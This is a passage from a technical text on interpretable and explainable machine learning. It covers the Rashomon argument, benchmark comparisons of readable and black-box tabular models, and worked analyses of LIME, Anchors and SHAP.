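The case for post hoc explanation is strongest where no readable model performs well. If a black box finds five more cancers per hundred than the best readable model, refusing to use it harms patients. Lipton warned that insisting on transparency could conflict with the larger aim of better health care. Rudin's proposal applies only when a readable model is equally good, so it does not rule out black boxes in such cases. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often readable models are as good as black boxes.

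### The Rashomon argument

Breiman also supplied the idea behind the best-known theoretical argument for readable models. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 features for a linear regression, and he noted that many of the resulting formulas usually fit almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Breiman saw it as a warning, because which features appear to matter depends on the formula chosen. Rudin used it to argue that if many different models are about equally accurate, one of them may well be simple.

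The Rashomon set makes this idea precise. For a class of models *F* and a measure of error *L*, it is

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε }

where *L*\* is the lowest error of any model in the class and ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr studied it in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They defined the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models in the class that belong to the set, and proved that accurate simple models exist under certain conditions.

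Under one condition, the simple models are a random sample from the larger class. If there are *m* of them and the Rashomon ratio is *r*, the chance that none is in the Rashomon set is about (1 − *r*)^*m*. With 10,000 simple models, this chance is less than one in 20,000 if the ratio is one in a thousand, but 99% if the ratio is one in a million. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of random sampling, which real trees and rule lists do not satisfy.

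Another condition is that every complex model has a simple one whose predictions differ by at most δ. If changing the predictions by δ can raise the error by at most *c* × δ, some simple model must come within *c* × δ of the lowest error. Semenova and colleagues also prove that the number of good simple models grows with the size of the Rashomon set, and that these models should perform about as well on new cases as in training. But requiring such a close match for every complex model already assumes most of what a sceptic would doubt. The condition fails for the sickness score if "simple" means a sum of one curve per symptom, but holds if it means a tree with four leaves, so the answer can also depend on which kind of simple model one tries.

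A task can have many accurate models without having a simple one. Changing every weight in a neural network by a millionth hardly affects its accuracy, so almost any task has countless accurate networks, and all of them may be unreadable.

Most real datasets may have Rashomon sets large and varied enough to include a readable model, but this is still a conjecture. Semenova and colleagues found supporting evidence in public datasets, where different learning algorithms tended to reach similar accuracy when the Rashomon ratio was large. They suggest that if several very different methods perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason why large ratios might be common. When outcomes are partly random, complex models tend to fit the noise, so analysts choose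 simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models are nearly optimal. Illness, re-arrest and loan default all seem to involve a good deal of randomness.

### Differences among readable models

The accuracy lost also depends on which readable model one uses. The largest comparison so far, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 methods, nine for predicting numbers (regression) and seven for yes/no outcomes (classification). The researchers started from a public collection of 450 datasets and removed synthetic and unsuitable ones, which left 137 for regression and 79 for classification. They trained on half of each dataset, tuned the settings on a quarter and tested on the last quarter, and did this four times with different splits. The models were kept fairly small, for example by limiting trees to a depth of six.

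In regression, EBMs ranked first. The next group contained three methods:

- symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula
- IGANN, an additive model whose curves come from neural networks
- linear regression on powers and products of the features, with a penalty that removes most of the terms

Single trees, plain linear models and nearest-neighbour prediction, which uses the most similar past cases, came last. The difference in accuracy between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. In a harder test, Billa and colleagues excluded a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested the models on that quarter, which is like pricing expensive houses with a model trained only on cheaper ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while trees and the regression with powers and products fell in the ranking.

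The methods had no such order on classification. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worst, but the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to use properties of a dataset, such as its size and how close it was to linear, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for regression but hardly at all for classification.

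The study shows that, at least in regression, a comparison can exaggerate how much accuracy readable models lose if the only ones it includes are a linear model and a tree. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how large the loss is.

### A survey on heart attacks

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared an EBM directly with black boxes. The ten models used answers from 442,067 people in a 2022 US health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack, which was true of 5.7%. One of the models was TabICL, a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. It takes a new table's training cases as input and predicts the outcome for other cases without further training.

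With all 39 features, every model had an AUC of about 0.89, as earlier studies of this survey had typically reported. But two of the features were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may well be consequences of the heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

| Model | AUC without the two features |
|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
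| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |

The EBM was 0.001 behind TabICL, well within the 0.005 margin that Bin Tareaf and colleagues had set in advance as negligible. The choice of features had an effect about fifty times as large as this difference. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

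Even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, so these survey answers seem to contain little that a complex model could exploit. Under the Rashomon argument, a readable model should do well in this situation. The result is weaker evidence about tables where the methods perform differently.

The EBM's readability also made it easier to see why the model missed a larger share of past heart attacks in women than in men. At a threshold meant to catch 85% of past heart attacks, it found 89% of those in men but only 75% of those in women, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The EBM's pair terms showed that sex was interacting with age, general health and smoking. Editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to one. Setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap just as much, so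 reducing the gap did not require a readable model.

### TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, shows a larger loss. It uses 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053 because they represented real prediction tasks on tables of moderate size. Its public leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. The leaderboard also gives an error gap, which is how far the lowest error any method achieved on a dataset is below a given method's error, averaged over all datasets.

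Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published the standings of 99 entries in *TabAbax* at the end of October 2026. The table shows a selection of them. LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular are tabular foundation models, and the other methods had their settings tuned for each dataset.

| Method | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4% |
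| CatBoost | 1,391 | 1,497 | 17% |
| XGBoost | 1,340 | 1,422 | 18% |
| EBM | 1,268 | 1,105 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,151 | 1,130 | 23% |
| Linear model | 1,027 | 397 | 35% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about two classification datasets, and almost ten regression datasets, for every one it loses. The best foundation models should beat the EBM nearly every time. For most of the classification datasets, the error is 1 minus the AUC. On that scale, TabICL's error in the heart attack study was less than 1% below the EBM's, which is much smaller than the average gap of 21%.

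The EBM ranks first among the readable models for regression in Billa and colleagues' comparison, but its Elo rating falls furthest behind the black boxes on these tasks. This may be partly because TabArena's regression datasets include physical quantities, such as the strength of concrete, the noise of an aerofoil and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. These quantities follow physical laws, probably with strong interactions and less randomness than human behaviour, so there is more structure for a flexible model to capture. The ratings are uncertain, though, because there are only 13 regression datasets.

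The loss has also grown. When TabArena opened in 2025, the error gap was 15.0% for a tuned EBM and 7.8% for tuned CatBoost. By October 2026 the gaps had risen to 21.2% and 16.9%, mainly because new foundation models had lowered the best errors. Boosted trees, the usual black boxes for tabular data when Rudin wrote in 2019, are now also well behind the best models.

The EBM entry is somewhat less readable than a single EBM, because TabArena by default combines eight fits of each model, and those fits may have different pair terms. The leaderboard includes no single decision tree or rule list, so it does not show how much accuracy those would lose.

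Developers can't yet tell from a dataset's general properties whether it will resemble the heart attack survey or the concrete data. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tested hundreds of such properties on TabArena's datasets. Only one was reliably associated with the advantage of foundation models over other methods, and it did not help predict that advantage on a new dataset. For now, the only dependable way to find out how much accuracy a readable model would give up on a given dataset is to train it alongside a less readable one and compare the results.

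### Images, sound and text

None of these results apply to raw images, sound or text. Erickson and colleagues excluded tables made from such data, including at least 16 datasets of handwritten digits or letters, because specialised methods now handle those tasks.

Readable models depend on features that mean the same thing in every case. A temperature of 39 degrees is a fever in any patient, so a curve for temperature makes sense. But the pixel at the centre of a photograph may show fur in one picture and sky in the next, and if a cat moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel around it changes while the correct answer stays the same. An additive model for grey images of 200 by 200 pixels would have 40,000 curves, each showing the average effect of brightness at one point, and a reader would learn almost nothing about cats from them. The model would also be inaccurate, because recognising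 an ear depends on many pixels together. Adding terms for pairs of pixels, of which there are about 800 million, would not be enough.

In a sound recording, each feature is the air pressure at one instant. If the speaker starts a tenth of a second later, the same feature falls in a different part of the word, so it means little by itself. Text is a partial exception, because word counts have some meaning by themselves and a linear model can use them to sort articles by topic. But word counts can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

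A neural network computes its own features, such as edges and then shapes, which people find hard to read. Rudin and others have tried to make part of this process readable. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. A reader can follow the sum, but the similarities still come from layers that nobody can read.

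Another approach is to turn the image into a table first. The 30 features in Krishnamoorthy's breast cancer example are measurements, such as radius and texture, taken from microscope images of cell nuclei. A readable model can use them because someone had already decided what was worth measuring. If a neural network makes the measurements instead, that step is still a black box that requires a post hoc method to explain.

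## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

A surrogate model imitates a black box by learning from its predictions instead of the true outcomes. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) did this for whole neural networks with TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a network into a single decision tree.

An ordinary decision tree has few training cases left towards the bottom, so it often chooses its lower splits badly. A tree that imitates a network can avoid this shortage because the network can label any number of invented cases. TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split, making up new ones that satisfied all the tests higher in the tree. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests, though one test could combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three symptoms".

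| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The imitation trees were more accurate than the trees C4.5 built from the original data. On the protein-coding data they used 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees. But their predictions differed from the network's on 4% to 14% of new cases. These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and a tree of 15 tests would probably miss much more of a modern network's behaviour.

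Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* that imitating a black box near one input is much more feasible than imitating the whole model. A linear model with a few weights may be accurate near that input even if it would be very inaccurate elsewhere, just as a straight line can closely fit a short stretch of a curve. Their method, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), therefore imitates the model only near the input being explained.

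### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, in an image. It marks each part as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The black box may use a different representation, such as converting words into long lists of numbers that nobody can read, but the explanation still refers to words.

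To explain the prediction for an input *x*, LIME then takes these steps:

1. Switch off a random selection of parts, deleting the words or turning the patches grey. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Run the black box *f* on each altered input *z* and record its output, such as the probability of "positive review".
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²). This function is the proximity kernel, and σ is its width.
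4. Choose the *K* parts that best predict the recorded outputs, using Lasso. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and LIME relaxes the penalty until *K* parts have entered the model.
5. Fit an ordinary weighted regression to those *K* parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In the general form of the method, the explanation is the model *g* that minimises

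Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the altered inputs, *z*′ is the list of switches for *z*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Here *g* is linear, and Ω is zero for up to *K* non-zero coefficients and infinite for more. Steps 4 and 5 only approximate the minimum, because trying every set of *K* parts would take too long. The framework also allows other readable models, such as small trees, and a different choice of weights makes the same kind of regression produce the Shapley values used in SHAP.

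LIME's running time depends mainly on how long the black box takes to run. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Inception misclassified an acoustic guitar in one photograph as electric, and the patches LIME highlighted included the fretboard, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

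Ribeiro and colleagues noted two limits of LIME. The switches may be unable to express what the model uses, as when a model labels sepia photographs "retro" and no single patch is responsible. The model may also be highly non-linear even near the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered inputs and showing the user the result.

### The sickness score and the width of the kernel

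In the sickness score example, the patient has both symptoms and a score of 2. The two symptoms can be switched on or off in only four combinations, so LIME can use each once. The squared distance is the number of symptoms switched off. The patient's combination therefore has weight 1, each combination with one symptom has weight *a* = exp(−1/σ²), and the combination with neither has weight *a*².

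The coefficient for fever is the weighted average score with fever minus the weighted average without it:

- With fever: (2 + 5*a*) / (1 + *a*)
- Without fever: (5 + 0*a*) / (1 + *a*)
- Coefficient: (5*a* − 3) / (1 + *a*)

Cough has the same coefficient.

| Kernel width σ | *a* | Coefficient of each symptom | Surrogate's score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −2.86 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.85 | 2.58 |
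| 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 0.78 | +0.50 | 3.53 |
| Very large | 1.00 | +1.00 | 4.00 |

With a very narrow kernel, LIME in effect compares the patient only with people who lack one of the symptoms. Removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so each coefficient approaches −3. With a very wide kernel, all four combinations count equally, and LIME produces the additive model from the section on GAMs. At an intermediate width of about 1.4, both symptoms appear irrelevant, although removing either one would more than double the score.

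Each row of the table is the correct solution to its own regression. A coefficient of −3 describes what would happen if this patient lost one symptom, while +1 describes the average effect of a symptom across all four combinations. Someone who sees only the coefficient can't tell which effect it describes, so the word "local" means little unless the explanation also gives the kernel width. Reporting the fit would also help, because with the widest kernel the surrogate removes only 2 of the 18 points of squared error.

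Most users leave the width at its default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the default for tables as ν = √(0.75*d*), where *d* is the number of features and the kernel is exp(−*D*² / 2ν²). With two features, *a* is about 0.72 and each symptom's coefficient is about +0.34. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from these coefficients that treating the patient's fever would lower the score.

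### Choosing which predictions to show

A developer who wants to check a whole model can't read thousands of explanations, and a random handful may all show the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed submodular pick, which selects a small, varied set of explained cases.

The method first explains every case in a collection. It then calculates each feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across all the explanations. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so adding a near-duplicate case does not increase coverage.

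Suppose four product reviews have these explanations, with every coefficient equal to 1:

| Review | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|
| A | boring, plot |
| B | boring, acting |
| C | boring, plot |
| D | price, delivery |

"Boring" has an importance of √3, or 1.73, "plot" has 1.41, and the others have 1 each. If the user has time for two reviews, the algorithm starts with A, which covers 3.15. It then picks D, which adds 2, because B would add only 1 and C nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite a proof that this greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible coverage.

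### Experiments with simulated and real users

To test whether LIME's explanations are faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models they could already read. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per prediction. On average, LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in small text classifiers, but it doesn't test whether the coefficients have the right size or sign, which is the problem with the sickness score.

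In a second test, they marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed. A simulated user had to identify the trustworthy predictions by making the same deletions in LIME's surrogate. On a scale where 100 is perfect, LIME scored between 92 and 97 for four kinds of black box. A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time, scored between 45 and 58. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the simpler method gives no coefficients and its simulated user therefore had to reject any prediction whose explanation contained even one untrustworthy word.

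The experiments with people used posts from online newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on the posts was 94.0% accurate on test posts from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after deleting many such words by hand. It was 88.6% accurate on the test posts, so test accuracy alone would have favoured the first classifier. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the second classifier was 69.0% accurate and the first 57.3%.

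They then asked crowdworkers with no training in machine learning which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations of six posts, with six words per explanation, and 100 workers tested each method of explaining and choosing posts. Workers were good at picking the better classifier with every method, and best with LIME and submodular pick. Since the simpler deletion method also worked well, much of the benefit seems to come from showing people any reasonable list of influential words.

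Other crowdworkers improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete from its training data. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier, it was considerably more accurate on the web pages.

In LIME's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, and answered again.

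| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The flaw also suited LIME because snow occupies particular patches of a photograph, which LIME can highlight. A classifier that relied on a sepia tint would have been much harder to catch.

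### What the coefficients measure in a table

A numeric feature such as temperature can't be switched off like a word, so by default LIME divides each one into four bins that contain equal numbers of training cases. To create a sample, it picks a bin for each feature at random and draws a value from that bin. The feature's switch is 1 if the drawn value falls in the same bin as the patient's value and 0 otherwise.

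Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. With a wide kernel and *p* bins, the coefficient for feature *j* approaches

*p* / (*p* − 1) × (average output when *j* is in the patient's bin − average output overall)

If we treat "present" and "absent" as two bins, the formula gives 2 × (3.5 − 3) = 1 for each symptom in the sickness score, as in the last row of the earlier table. It also shows that a wide kernel produces averages over the whole range of the other features.

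Some of the consequences are reassuring. LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that the model ignores. For an additive model, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own curve. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed for a simplified version of LIME that when the model being explained is linear, the coefficients are proportional to the model's weights.

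However, two patients whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the black box gives them different predictions. Two nearly identical patients can also get very different explanations if their values fall on either side of a bin boundary.

The number of bins can even give an important feature a coefficient of zero. Suppose a risk score rises by one point per year of age, and ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With four bins, a 45-year-old falls in the 25–50 bin, where the average age is 37.5. The average across the other three bins is 54.2, so age gets a coefficient of −16.7. With five bins, the same person falls in the 40–60 bin. The average age is 50 both in that bin and across the other four, so age gets a coefficient of zero. The zero is defensible as a comparison with people of other ages, but a reader would probably conclude that the model ignores age.

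In a real wine dataset, Garreau and von Luxburg also found coefficients that changed sign with the kernel width. They recommend a wide kernel because all coefficients shrink towards zero when the kernel is very narrow and behave erratically at intermediate widths. The narrowest kernel gives the clearest local answer for the sickness score, but there the two switches produce only four possible inputs and LIME uses them all. With many features, almost no random samples fall close to the original.

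The analysis also extends to other kinds of data, including images. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found that with a wide kernel, a patch gets a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher when the patch is present. Most users already read the highlighted patches in roughly this way.

### Unstable explanations and unrealistic samples

LIME chooses its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. With a very wide kernel, both symptoms in the sickness score should get +1. But suppose LIME draws ten samples, of which three have both symptoms, three only fever, one only cough and three neither. The regression then gives fever +2.33 and cough −0.33, although the score treats them identically. If another run drew one sample with only fever and three with only cough, the two weights would be swapped.

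Taking more samples reduces this noise. Widening the kernel also reduces it, because the coefficients vary less when the heavily weighted samples are more spread out. But a linear model fits worse over a larger area, so the surrogate becomes less faithful near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) confirms both effects of widening the kernel in experiments and proposes choosing a width that balances them.

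LIME's explanations can be stable but inaccurate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network's predictions on eight datasets. Repeated runs of LIME agreed almost perfectly, with average similarities between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means that the coefficients are in the same proportions. But on five of the datasets the linear surrogate reproduced less than 55% of the variation in the network's outputs around the input, and on images of digits only 24%. Replacing the linear model with a tree that has smooth splits improved the fit on seven of the eight datasets, including from 30% to 96% on California house prices. The tree's explanations are harder to read and, on some datasets, less stable.

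A surrogate can fit well on average but poorly at the input it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted surrogates to random samples around inputs near a neural network's decision boundary, without LIME's proximity weights. The average squared error was 0.109 close to the input but 0.054 overall, because only 4% of the test samples were that close.

LIME also samples each feature independently, ignoring any correlations between them. In census data, for example, it may create a husband who has never married. The black box wasn't trained on such people, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but those predictions still influence the explanation. Burger applied an anomaly detector to LIME's samples for 250 people in a US census dataset. The detector flagged 35.9% of the samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records. Only 0.2% were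 physically impossible, such as those with negative working hours.

Burger then fitted LIME's surrogate to samples taken from the most similar real people instead. Its average squared error on real people near the input was 0.006, compared with 0.017 when fitted to LIME's own samples, and the most important feature was different in 90% of cases. LIME's own samples also cover a wider range, so unrealistic combinations may not be the only reason for the difference.

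Burger also shuffled the values of every feature among the similar people, which breaks the links between features but keeps each feature's range. The surrogates' error hardly changed, but the most important feature changed in 20% of cases. Even a new sample from the same people changed it in 8%. Two surrogates can imitate a black box about equally well and still rank different features first, so measuring fidelity can't show which ranking is right.

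These weaknesses are unintentional, but a developer can also deliberately build a model so that explanations of this kind look harmless.

### Stabilised variants

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogued nearly 50 variants of LIME. Most alter one of its steps:

| Variant | Change to LIME |
|---|---|
| S-LIME | Estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs |
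| DLIME | Groups the training data into clusters and uses real cases near the input, with no random sampling |
| BayLIME | Combines the samples with prior knowledge about the coefficients |
| GLIME | Draws samples close to the input instead of drawing them widely and giving most of them little weight |
| MeLIME | Generates samples that resemble the training data |

Others adapt LIME to sound, graphs or time series, and researchers have fitted similar surrogates to text generated by language models.

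It is hard to say which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many of the papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. The repairs can also conflict. DLIME, for instance, removes the randomness between runs, but it requires access to the training data and enough real cases near the input.

### Anchors: a rule instead of coefficients

LIME's coefficients don't indicate how far from the input they apply. In one review, "not" may count as positive because it occurs in "not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect the same in "not good". In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues defined three properties of any explanation, based on whether people can use it to predict a model's behaviour accurately. Coverage is how often people think they can predict what the model will do, precision is how often those predictions are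 right, and effort is how much work it takes to make them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's next method, described in *Anchors* (2018), returns a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". A rule is an anchor if the black box gives the same prediction for nearly all altered inputs that satisfy it (for example, at least 95%). The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. It tests each candidate on random inputs that satisfy the rule, and takes more samples where it is still unclear which candidate is better. Among the rules that qualify as anchors, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs.

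For the patient with a sickness score of 2, the anchor is "fever and cough", which is always right but covers only patients exactly like this one. If half of the samples with fever also have a cough, only half of them score 2, so "fever" alone is not an anchor for that score. It is an anchor for the prediction that the score is above 0, and it covers half of all patients. Neither anchor depends on a kernel width. But an anchor gives only a sufficient condition for the prediction, so it doesn't show that losing one symptom would raise this patient's score to 5.

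In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. Anchors depend on how the algorithm samples the features outside the rule, so a rule that holds for 95% of artificial inputs may be less reliable on real ones. The Alan Turing Institute adds that numeric features need bins, as in LIME, and that checking a rule takes many samples. It also notes that near a complicated decision boundary, the algorithm may find no rule precise enough, or only one so long that it merely describes the input.

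## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

In the sickness example, LIME gave each symptom a coefficient from about −3 to +1, depending on the kernel width. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, takes its weights from a rule in game theory for sharing winnings among the members of a team, so there is no kernel width to choose.

### Shapley's rule

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a way to evaluate in advance what each player can expect from a game. Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl enter a quiz as a team and win $1 for every question that their best member answers correctly. Adam answers five, Ben four and Carl none, so the team wins $5. Ben's answers added nothing to the prize, but without Adam, Ben would have won the team $4.

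Shapley's solution is to imagine the players arriving one at a time. Each player's share is the amount their arrival adds to the prize, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Adam adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, Ben, Carl | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam, Carl, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Adam, Carl | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben, Carl, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Carl, Adam, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
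| Carl, Ben, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **0** |

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For *M* players, with *v*(*S*) for the amount that a group *S* would win by itself, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

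where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out player *i*, and |*S*| is the size of the group. The bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. Ben alone comes before Adam in one order out of six, for example, and the formula gives 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, players with identical roles get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

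### From games to predictions

To explain a prediction this way, one treats the features as players and the model's output as the prize. The value *v*(*S*) is then the model's output given only the features in *S*, but most models need a value for every feature.

Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) wanted to measure the importance of correlated features in linear regressions. They used Shapley's average, which let such features share the credit. This meant training a separate model for each subset of features, so 20 features would require about a million regressions.

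Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010, 2014) used a single trained model. To leave a feature out, they replaced its value with values from the training data and averaged the outputs. They also sampled subsets instead of trying them all. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) independently proposed a nearly identical sampling method as part of a broader framework, Quantitative Input Influence.

Lundberg and Lee then pointed out that all three methods produce explanations of the same form as LIME:

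*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*′₁ + … + φ_M *z*′_M

The *z*′ᵢ are the same on/off switches as in LIME, and φ₀ is the output with every feature absent. Two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, also fit this form. Lundberg and Lee called methods of this form "additive feature attribution methods" and argued that the φᵢ should always be Shapley values.

For the sickness score, a natural reference input is a patient with no symptoms, whose score is 0. If fever comes first, it adds 5 and cough then subtracts 3. If cough comes first, it adds 5 and fever then subtracts 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a value of (5 − 3) / 2 = +1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2.

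No patient's sickness score changes by one point when a symptom appears or disappears. The +1 is an average of two very different effects. It would be the same if patients with one symptom scored 50, because fever would then add 50 when it came first and subtract 48 when it came second.

### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee justified the use of Shapley values by three properties that they thought any additive explanation should have:

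- **Local accuracy:** φ₀ and the scores of the features present add up to the model's output for this input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall.

LIME can violate local accuracy. With a kernel width of 1, its surrogate gave the patient a score of 2.58 instead of 2. As an example of consistency, suppose the score for having both symptoms rises from 2 to 4. Each symptom then contributes two more points than before when it is added second and the same as before when it is added first, so its Shapley value rises from +1 to +2.

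Lundberg and Lee presented a theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties. It rests largely on Young (1985), who proved that Shapley's rule is the only one that is efficient (the shares add up to the total), symmetric (identical players get equal shares) and strongly monotonic, which corresponds to consistency. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they believed it followed from consistency.

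Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, showed that the three properties do not guarantee equal scores for features that affect the prediction identically. The counterexample uses one fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. If cough always arrives first, cough gets +5 and fever gets −3. These scores have all three properties, even though the two symptoms have the same effect on the prediction. Van Batenburg also found an error in the 2017 formula, which counts a feature among those that arrived before it. In one example, the scores from the printed formula add up to 1 when they should add up to 2.

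The theorem holds once the formula is corrected, symmetry is included as a condition, and the conditions apply only to features present in the input. Few people would object to symmetry, so these changes hardly weaken the case for Shapley values.

A more serious limit is that the theorem takes *v*(*S*) as given, so someone first has to decide what the model's output is when a feature is absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in the method. An absent feature can take a fixed reference value, a range of values from background data, or only values plausible given the known features. Each definition has its own unique Shapley values. If "absent" means an average over four equally common kinds of patient, the starting value is 3 instead of 0, and each symptom gets −0.5 instead of +1.

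### Kernel SHAP: the same scores from a regression

With 30 features there are 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion, and the formula needs the model's output for each. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling avoids evaluating every subset but draws separate samples for each feature. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together from one shared set of model outputs.

It works like LIME but has no penalty for complexity, and it gives each combination the weight

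π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [*C*(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)]

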